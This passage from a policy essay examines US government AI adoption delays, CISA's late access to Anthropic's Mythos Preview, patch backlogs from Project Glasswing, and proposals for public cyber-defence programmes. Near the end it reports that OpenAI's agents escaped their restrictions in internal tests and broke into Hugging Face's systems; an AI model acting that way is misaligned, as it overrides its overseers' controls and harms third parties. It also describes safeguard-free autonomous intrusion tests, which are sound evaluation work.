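4. Security approval. Cloud services go through FedRAMP, the government's common security review. The agency then assesses its own system before giving it an "authorization to operate".
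5. Data access. The model needs patient records in a form it can read, on machines that may lawfully hold them.
6. Staff skill. Someone has to connect the model to the records, and doctors have to learn how it goes wrong.
7. Rules for use. The hospital has to decide who may use the summaries, who checks them, and what happens after a mistake.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, reports that federal agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year, which begins in October. An agency that first heard of a model in April 2026 would therefore be planning its spending for the year starting in October 2027, when better models will probably have replaced it.

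The other delay comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires White House approval for many government surveys and forms. Approval takes six to nine months, and the hospital could have to wait for it before asking patients whether the summaries helped them. Getting both the money and the approval would take 18 months if the hospital sought them at the same time, or 24 to 27 months if it sought one after the other.

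Security approval causes a different problem because FedRAMP and the agency's own assessment both suit software that rarely changes. The agency checks a system at one moment, and a major change usually requires another assessment, but AI companies replace their models several times a year. One solution is to approve the product and let the supplier update the model inside it. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models reached federal agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorisation. Approving the product this way saves time, but the hospital would still need to check that the new model is no worse at summaries.

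An agency that takes 18 months to adopt the best commercial model ends up with one that is 18 months old, which is not much better than Apertus was at its launch. Being behind commercial models would therefore matter less for a public model that an agency could use immediately. But adopting a public model still requires most of the same steps, such as preparing the records and training the doctors.

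### Who is using AI in the US government?

Brookings studied the lists of AI uses that federal agencies published from 2023 to 2025, along with job advertisements, White House guidance and public comments on regulation. It also interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times as many as in 2023.

The lists are a rough guide because each agency compiles its own and they count differently. Some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI, occasionally more than once. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies do not have to report. Part of the growth comes from clearer instructions about what to include.

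Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the reported AI uses in the past three years. In 2025, agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses, compared with five for agencies with fewer than 1,000.

Size explains much of this gap. A small agency with five uses and fewer than 1,000 employees has at least one use for every 200 employees. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported about 370 uses for several hundred thousand employees, or fewer than one per thousand. A single use can serve one office or a whole department, so neither ratio measures how many people benefit. The trend is more worrying, because the average for large agencies rose from 114 to 211 in a year, while the average for small ones went from four to five.

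Among reported projects for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60 percent were pilots or earlier. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of fully deployed projects but only about half of those still in development. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, in which case the newer projects will stay in-house, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to turn them into working services. If the second explanation is right, a shared team of public engineers could be very useful.

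Brookings found that the main obstacles were a shortage of skilled staff, a culture that discourages risk, slow purchasing and budgeting, and public distrust of AI. Fewer than 3 percent of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government advertised from 2016 mentioned AI. The share reached about 8 percent in 2024, but hiring then fell, and agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when the study was published. Several technologists who had expanded a successful pilot said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment.

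Some agencies put AI into service without finishing the required paperwork, so the rules for use do not always slow them down. Agencies are supposed to describe their testing, monitoring and appeals process for each "high-impact" use, where the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. In 2025, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of this information. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies skipped the tests or did them without reporting them.

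### The dangers of being slow and of being rushed

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought argues that the American government is falling behind the companies it has to oversee. She worries that it will be unable to cope with the dangers AI creates. If AI improves faster and faster, a government that stays two years behind will face a growing gap in ability. Its tools could then be too weak to stop automated cyberattacks or check a company's safety claims.

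She adds that being slow now makes a rush more likely later. A serious breach of government systems, for instance, could embarrass the president into ordering every agency to modernise at once. Officials would then have less time to test the new systems or train staff. The systems would also be more capable, and so more dangerous if they failed. There might be fewer suppliers too, which would weaken the government's negotiating position.

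Vaintrob recommends steady adoption with strong testing, plus preparation for both a government that stays slow and one that suddenly rushes to adopt AI. She warns that whoever controls the government's AI could use it to influence decisions or access sensitive data, and that visible adoption by the United States could push other countries into a race.

Vaintrob's evidence that the government lags is reasonable. For example, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Her claim that gradual adoption is much safer than a rush rests on general reasoning, as a critic pointed out in an online discussion of the essay. Vaintrob replied that she would welcome more analysis but was fairly confident in the claim.

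The same critic worried most that governments would come to depend on AI. Officials who rely on it would harm their own work by restricting it. The critic suggested that a government that used Microsoft Office everywhere would similarly be slow to ban it if it turned out to be dangerous. The critic also argued that government contracts would give AI companies more money to build powerful systems sooner, and that better software would not help governments regulate AI well because they lack the will to do so.

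Vaintrob shares the worry about dependence but thinks it would be worse for a government to lack AI or expertise. Such a government would regulate badly or leave the job to the companies, and she argues that regulating takes both will and competence. It would also be especially easy to influence if it had only one supplier. She expects government contracts to make little difference to company revenue because private customers spend far more.

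This only partly answers the objection. A government can hire experts who understand AI without making its daily work depend on AI. Using several suppliers, or keeping a public model in reserve, would make the government less dependent on any one company but not less dependent on AI.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though its own agencies were using an earlier one. This suggests that officials were still willing to restrict a supplier they found useful. But the agencies had been using the earlier model for only weeks or months and could keep it. Restricting a system that had run pension payments for ten years would be much harder.

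### How CISA got Claude Mythos

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the agencies Vaintrob most wanted to adopt AI. It protects civilian government networks and helps organisations such as power companies and water utilities defend themselves. She imagined CISA continuously testing important systems for weaknesses. A year later, Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed well suited to the job. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public.

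By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the government. In February 2026 it had refused to remove safeguards that prevented the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by naming the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump said that every federal agency should stop using its products. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, but the court case continued. The events that followed show how long CISA had to wait:

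- 11 March: The White House held a meeting on AI for cyber defence. Its *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urged agencies to prepare faster.
- Early April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations. It had briefed CISA on the model's abilities but did not give it access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*.
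- 19 April: Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, already had the model. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court.
- Early May: Anthropic briefed the heads of technology at federal agencies itself, because the White House had given them no guidance.
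- Early June: President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. As Cybersecurity Dive reported, CISA now had to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get AI security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate".
- About 10 June: CISA received full access to Mythos Preview.
- 17 June: The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had still not set clear terms for using it, an official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.
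- 6 July: Sources told Reuters that a CISA team was scanning government code with Mythos and had found many flaws. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) carried the report, which could not establish how serious the flaws were or how much code the team had checked.

CISA, the agency responsible for civilian government networks, waited about nine weeks for access to the model and started using it within another four. That is fast compared with an 18-month budget cycle, but the model's first users could start looking for flaws in their own systems about nine weeks before CISA could.

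### Why did it take nine weeks?

The NSA had Anthropic's Mythos model within about two weeks of its announcement, so neither the technology nor the law required CISA to wait nine weeks. The dispute was over Pentagon contracts, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic could still do business with civilian agencies such as CISA. If CISA had moved as fast as the NSA, it would have had the model about seven weeks sooner.

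Better shared infrastructure might have eliminated some of those weeks. Anthropic chose the first users, and CISA, the government's main cyber agency, was not among them. A standing contract could have required the company to offer CISA new security models as soon as anyone outside the company received them. CISA could then have scanned other agencies' systems for them, so dozens of technology chiefs would not have had to arrange access separately. Officials were discussing such a plan by June, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). CISA already had a precedent in its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which supplies security tools to federal agencies (Starks, *What’s next for CISA's CDM program*, 2026).

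But a contract is not much use if the White House tells agencies not to use it. In Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, one source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said that many technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked". Another said that the cyber director's office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. Both spoke anonymously, and the office did not comment, so it is hard to know how strict the policy was. There is stronger evidence that guidance was missing in June, and only the White House could provide it.

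The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing limited computing power and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. More public computing might ease the shortage if Anthropic agreed to run its model on government machines, but it would not address the security concern.

The effect of staff cuts is harder to isolate. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and it never replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes sources who say the agency had little influence on the government's response to Mythos. An agency with more senior experts might have pressed harder for access in April. But nobody has shown that the cuts caused the delay, and the remaining staff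 began using the model quickly once they had access.

The staff cuts probably matter more for the work that follows a scan than for the scan itself. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, decide which ones are urgent, and get the responsible agency to fix them without breaking anything. A faster scanner increases this work. By late May, CISA was planning to hire more than 300 people, although the president's budget proposal would have cut up to 766 jobs.

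A central role for CISA also depends on political support, which remained uncertain. In November, the agency was absent from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run essential services.

So a standing contract and a shared scanning service might have removed most of the seven weeks under a White House that wanted CISA to have Mythos, but almost none under the White House of spring 2026.

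### What public infrastructure could shorten

The best way to speed up adoption is to do the slow work before a new model arrives. The government can do much of this work once for many agencies, even if companies supply every model.

Standing contracts would let agencies order a new model under terms they had already agreed to. GSA already negotiates shared prices for software, and in late September 2026 it issued a standard clause for AI purchases, which could save agencies from each writing their own. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Agencies would need contracts with several suppliers, because a dispute with one could otherwise leave them without a supplier.

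Agencies also need money to pay for a contract. The Technology Modernization Fund provides money outside the normal budget cycle and has supported more than 60 projects. But applicants must write detailed multi-year plans and generally have to repay the money, which may deter an agency that only wants to run a short trial. The fund's legal authority also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it. A smaller fund with quick decisions and no repayment would suit short trials better.

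Vaintrob proposes letting a security approval carry over from one agency to another, which would stop agencies from repeating each other's checks. The veterans' hospital could then accept another department's review of the model and its cloud service, and check only how the service connects them to patient records. But a mistake in the first review would spread to every agency that relied on it, so someone would have to keep monitoring the service and be able to withdraw the approval everywhere at once.

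Shared testing would help agencies decide whether a new model is worth using. A public team could keep a set of typical government tasks, such as summarising records, translating letters and finding known flaws in old code, and test each new model on them within days of its release. Small agencies would gain the most, since few could afford such a team. The published results could also supply some of the risk information missing from many high-impact uses. Agencies would still need local tests, because a model that summarises one hospital's records accurately might misread another's abbreviations.

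Preparing data takes longer than any of this. Government records are often fragmented or not digitised, and agencies have different rules about who may see them. A secure data environment is a protected computer system where an agency keeps cleaned-up records and lets approved models work on them. Building one can take years, but once it is built, each new model can use it straight away. The agency can copy any open-weight model into the environment, but it can add a proprietary model only if the model's owner agrees or the environment sits in a cloud where the owner already offers it.

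Agencies also need people who can start at short notice. Vaintrob suggests "standby" teams of outside AI experts whom the government could borrow in a crisis under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that allows temporary transfers. They would need security clearances and practice with government systems in advance, or they would lose time during the crisis waiting for access. Experts on loan from AI companies could also have a conflict of interest when they recommend products. Permanent public staff would avoid that problem and keep what they learned from earlier crises. CISA's quick start with Mythos supports keeping permanent staff, since the team that did the scanning already assessed security across government.

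With all this in place, an agency could probably start using a new model within weeks for a job it already does with an older one. The NSA and CISA cases suggest this is realistic for experts who search code for flaws. The veterans' hospital would need longer the first time, because its doctors have to check the summaries against the full records before they can trust them.

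## Does early access to AI help defenders?

CISA received Claude Mythos Preview about nine weeks after the model's first users. How much that wait mattered depends on what the first users did with their head start.

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software, so a model that finds them is useful to both. Once they find a flaw, the defender writes a repair, called a patch, while the attacker uses the flaw to break in. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let a criminal run a perfect copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have since patched it, but a criminal with the same model could have found it too.

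*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. For instance, attackers need only one way in and can choose when to strike, while defenders can monitor and change the networks they control. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so no single answer applies to all cyber conflict. Early access is meant to shift the balance towards defenders by letting them use a new capability first.

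### When is a head start long enough?

Early access protects an organisation from a flaw if it meets this condition:

**Time to get access + time to find the flaw + time to repair it < time until attackers have a comparable model**

Repair has to include installing the patch, because a patch does nothing for a hospital that still runs the old version.

Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in 40 weeks (the numbers here are invented). A software company gets access immediately, finds its flaws in 4 weeks and repairs them in another 10, so it finishes in week 14. A water utility waits 9 weeks for access and takes 6 to find its flaws. Its repairs then take 30 weeks, because it depends on suppliers for patches and can rarely switch off its pumps to install them. It finishes in week 45, five weeks after attackers get their model. Either immediate access or cutting six weeks from the repairs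 would have let it finish in time.

Even if the utility misses the deadline, it may have repaired most of its flaws by week 40, including the worst ones. But a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who has not installed it. By convention, researchers therefore keep the details of a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner.

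Defenders do not know how long their head start will last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### Three levels of access

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a way to decide who should get such models. Its *Asymmetry by Design* calls the approach differential access, which means shaping access to AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS reasons that withholding a model from everyone would not hold attackers back for long, because they could use open-weight models from just behind the frontier or steal a better one, and some governments could build their own. Defenders without similar tools would then be worse off.

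The framework has three levels, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

| Level | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk, such as those open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use them too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk | Users who pass identity checks and accept monitoring | Hard to run, and may discourage use |
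| Deny by default | Highest-risk, such as those that rival a state's hackers | A few carefully vetted defenders | Most defenders go without |

A developer also has to rate each defender on how safely it could use the model and how much harm an attack on it would cause. A large cloud company scores highly on both. A rural hospital is essential to its patients but may have nobody who can run the model or check its findings. For such organisations, the framework favours working through the software suppliers and security companies that already serve them.

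Giving the model to one software maker could help thousands of hospitals, because the maker's patches protect every customer who installs them. This answers the objection that the best-protected organisations get the best tools first, as long as suppliers write the patches and hospitals install them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started close to "deny by default". In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to these and later participants, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

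Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000, of which it considered 400 serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

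In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A single hospital would therefore be far too small to join and would benefit only through its suppliers.

In August, Anthropic found a way to reach smaller organisations. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that security companies can build the newer Mythos 5 into products that return only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert. The customer cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it much harder to misuse. This is closer to managed access, and it suits a hospital with no AI experts better than direct access would.

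### How many flaws have developers repaired?

The May update gives no figure for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. The best public figures come from a related effort, in which Anthropic scans open-source software and reports flaws to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The security project Openwall (2026) recorded the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November.

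| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched almost tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Anthropic also had a list of almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which no outside expert had reviewed.

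A simple formula shows what it would take to catch up:

**Future backlog = current backlog + weeks × (new reports per week − repairs per week)**

At the actual rates, the backlog grows by about 126 flaws a week. If maintainers could repair 200 a week, a hypothetical rate almost nine times the real one, the backlog would shrink by 51 a week and take 87 weeks to clear. That is much longer than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected defenders to have. If a better model then doubled the number of weekly reports, the backlog would grow again, by almost 100 a week.

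Maintainers can do better by repairing the most dangerous flaws first. If a fifth of the backlog were urgent (also an invented figure), they would have about 890 flaws to fix first. Not counting new reports, this would take less than five weeks at the invented rate, or nine months at the real one.

Maintainers need reliable severity ratings to fix the worst flaws first, and Claude's ratings appear too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares them with the maintainers' ratings. The maintainers rated 51.3 percent of the flaws as high or critical, but Claude rated 91.5 percent that way, so a maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat almost every flaw as urgent.

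Garrity also found that in September the public ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard listed only 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. The ledger had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own data on software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger. The dashboard's figure could still be right, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice.

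Other problems with the data make the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Maintainers will leave some flaws unpatched, even ones that outside experts confirmed, because no attacker could realistically reach them. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it understates how long patching takes because the slowest repairs had yet to happen. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

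### Why some repairs are faster

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix flaws reported by outsiders. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security that scans a company's code and suggests patches. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, because a company can change its own code straight away, while an outsider who finds an open-source flaw has to report it confidentially and wait for the maintainers to fix it.

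Customers did this with a model that Anthropic sold to the public. The flaws may have been easier than those Mythos finds, but the result suggests that many organisations could make a lot of progress with ordinary models before they need special access.

A hospital or water utility owns little of the software it runs, so it has to wait for patches and then install them. The Record reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it.

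Installing patches is slow for good reasons. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the views of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's program can check whether it has broken in, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender works on systems that people are using, and a bad patch could shut down the service it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. This makes defence slower than attack even when both sides have the same model.

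### Daybreak and Anthropic's infrastructure programme

Two programmes from autumn 2026 try to reach organisations that cannot easily use a powerful model by themselves. OpenAI announced the larger one, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, on 3 September. It offers $1 billion of subsidised access to OpenAI's security models and products, along with training and technical support. OpenAI wants defenders to use the full $1 billion within six months.

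OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity providers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with few security staff. The programme begins in the United States, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries. Defenders can use the models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, decide which flaws are most serious, and write and test patches. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with cyber defence, adds guided training for a first group of government and water system staff.

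The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out. A utility therefore cannot use it to replace an obsolete control system or hire an engineer to install patches. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that even applicants who meet the criteria may not receive funding or access, or get an answer by any particular date.

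OpenAI has published little about results. When it announced the programme, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak, but these included security companies, defence organisations and police forces as well as the small utilities the new money is for. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI had also offered American states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus other help. It reports that teams used this support to write patches and confirm that they worked while the water kept running. This is encouraging because installing patches without interrupting service is one of the hardest parts of fixing flaws, but OpenAI does not say how many utilities did this or how many flaws they fixed.

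Anthropic followed on 8 October with its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It supplies models, engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect infrastructure, such as Dragos, CrowdStrike and Rockwell Automation. These companies find and fix flaws in their customers' systems, so a water utility does not need to learn how to use the model. Anthropic is starting with a small group of infrastructure providers to learn what works (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). It has also offered models and technical support to more than half of American states.

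Anthropic says several of the companies are already fixing flaws with Claude, but has given no totals. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing. If utilities have to pay, the poorest may get nothing. It is also unclear how the companies will install patches without disrupting their customers' services.

Anthropic also began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up. It sends the results without human review, which removes one bottleneck but leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms. Some large projects had asked for everything the model found, so this will probably suit teams with time to check the reports, though a lone volunteer may be better off with a few verified ones.

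### Attacks in late 2026

In late November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were working faster, more persistently and at lower cost, often using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kind of weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

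The attackers evidently did not need a model as capable as Mythos. An organisation that had neglected basic security was already vulnerable to attackers using weaker models, however long Anthropic kept its best one from the public. Installing existing patches would help such an organisation more than early access to a model that finds new flaws. The NCSC's annual review from the same month supports this. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even hackers linked to foreign states often used flaws that victims could have patched.

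A week after the NCSC's warning, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for much stronger models. The British institute tests AI on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network in these tests. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it.

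The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team to respond, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be a harder target. But many small hospitals and utilities have nobody watching their networks at night, so the simulation may be more realistic for them.

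The result also gives a rough idea of how long Glasswing's head start lasted. Within eight months of the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI had models that could beat a harder network than the one Mythos beat in April. This fits Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months, although the institute has not yet tested other companies' models on the harder network. Attackers would still have to get around OpenAI's safeguards, steal a model or wait for an open-weight one to catch up. The wait may be short if Schneier and Sanders were right in August that the best free models are only a few months behind.

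A month before the institute published its results, the maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the reported open-source flaws. So the head start was long enough for organisations like Mozilla, which could fix their own software quickly, but too short for much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on.

### Did fewer attacks succeed?

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover flaws, patches, credits and approved organisations, but do not show whether fewer attacks succeeded. The closest evidence is a single case in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account.

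National trends cannot settle the question either. Attacks rose in autumn 2026, but they might have risen more without these programmes. Comparing Glasswing partners with other organisations would also be misleading. The partners tend to have better security to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of early access, but their patches protect outsiders too, which would hide some of that benefit.

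Some indirect evidence suggests that finding flaws early matters. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If separate groups of defenders find the same flaws, attackers can probably find them too, so at least some of the repairs are likely to close holes that attackers would otherwise have used. But 18 cases are too few to show how often this happens.

Daybreak could provide better evidence. If more utilities qualify than OpenAI can help at once, it could choose by lottery which ones go first, then compare them with those still waiting. Successful attacks on any one utility are rare, so comparing the number of attacks that succeed over a few months might not reveal a difference. Researchers could also measure how long each utility takes to install urgent patches and have independent testers try to break in.

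## What could a public programme for defenders add?

OpenAI decides which utilities receive subsidised access through Daybreak, and Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners. OpenAI also wants the utilities to use up their access within six months, by early March 2027. A public programme could instead rank hospitals and utilities by how much harm an attack on them would do, and keep helping them after a company's offer ends.

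A public programme could also seek out organisations that AI companies rarely meet. In September 2026, OpenAI hosted utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population. The group must include many of the largest utilities, which are the most likely to have a security team already. The week before, more than 150 organisations had signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asking governments to fund cyber defence. They also asked AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The published signatories include many banks, software makers and security companies, but no hospitals or water utilities.

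### Three designs for a public role

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the think tank IAPS, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the federal government itself negotiate access for defenders. A White House task force would decide which systems matter most, and agencies would list the security programmes that could use better models. Officials would then sign agreements with AI developers to give federal agencies, their contractors and some outside organisations, such as utilities, access to future models as well as current ones. These agreements would resemble the standing contract that might have got Mythos to CISA sooner.

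The agreements would also include cheaper models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions.

They also want agencies to search for flaws in software the government wrote for itself, because nobody else is responsible for repairing it. They want CISA and the NSA to try automated break-in tests on federal networks. If the tests work, CISA could offer them to utilities and local governments. National laboratories would help build AI systems that recommend other protections for hospitals and utilities that cannot install every patch.

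Most of this would reach federal systems first. It also relies heavily on CISA, which has had no visible role in the White House's new AI task force.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, start with the organisations at the back of the queue. They compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which buys time but cures nobody, and want a programme modelled on the vaccine drive Operation Warp Speed. It would have three stages:

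1. Triage. The government decides whom to help first. Ee and Kraprayoon would look at how long a service takes to recover as well as how many people depend on it, since parts of the power grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant can take days.
2. Translation. Developers, security companies and operators turn a general model into a tool that works in a hospital or a pumping station. They test it on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real system, where a mistake harms nobody.
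3. Distribution. Publicly funded engineers install the tools on site and teach the staff to use them.

Part of the second stage already exists. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital twins of whole hospitals.

Ee and Kraprayoon think security companies have little reason to build products for small, scattered customers with old equipment and no money. The market moves quickly for some customers, as more than 35 products and services now use Daybreak's models, but OpenAI describes those customers as "enterprise defenders". Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that the government promise to buy any tool that performs well enough on government networks. This would attract suppliers, though a tool that suits a federal office may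 be useless in a pumping station. They do not estimate the whole programme's cost.

The two proposals differ mainly in what the government would obtain. Under the IAPS memo, it would mostly obtain access, standards and software, while *Beyond Glasswing* adds people to do the work. Kraprayoon co-wrote both, so their points of agreement are not independent.

The third design comes from OpenAI, a supplier. Its blueprint of 21 October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to invest in cyber defence, strengthen public institutions and give defenders advanced AI. It also proposes that governments require AI developers, companies that host models, companies that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control. One reason OpenAI gives is its own failure in July, when its agents escaped their restrictions during internal tests and broke into the systems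 of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI has an interest in this plan, because governments that buy AI for defenders may buy it from OpenAI. Security rules for hosts would also apply to its competitors, and presumably to small non-profits such as the Public AI Inference Utility, which could find them harder to meet. But the rules would bind OpenAI too, and the blueprint attributes much of the problem to insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which a subscription to a better model would not fix.

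Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, doubts that anyone should choose the beneficiaries. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that companies should make their best cyber models widely available and watch for abuse. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on a service that monitors and blocks them when open-weight models are only a few months behind. If he is right, a public programme should put little effort into negotiating early access and most of it into helping defenders use what is already on sale. Ee and Kraprayoon's second and third stages would change little.

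### Could a 30-day window protect a hospital?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a form of early government access to "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

Under the executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government's access therefore comes before a programme like Glasswing starts, and possibly well before the public can use the model. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence. An earlier outline had given the government 90 days, according to Washington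 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

A hospital gets nothing directly from those 30 days, because only the federal government has the model. It could benefit if officials used the time to search for vulnerabilities in the software that hospitals depend on and reported them to the suppliers. The order mentions confidentiality, restrictions on use and nondisclosure, but doesn't specify whether officials should do this. An agency could spend the whole month measuring how dangerous the model is.

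In the earlier example of a head start, the water utility finished its 30 weeks of repairs in week 45, five weeks after attackers had a comparable model. If a federal team had searched for and found the same flaws during the 30-day window, before the countdown began, only the repairs would have remained, and the utility would have finished 10 weeks before attackers had that model.

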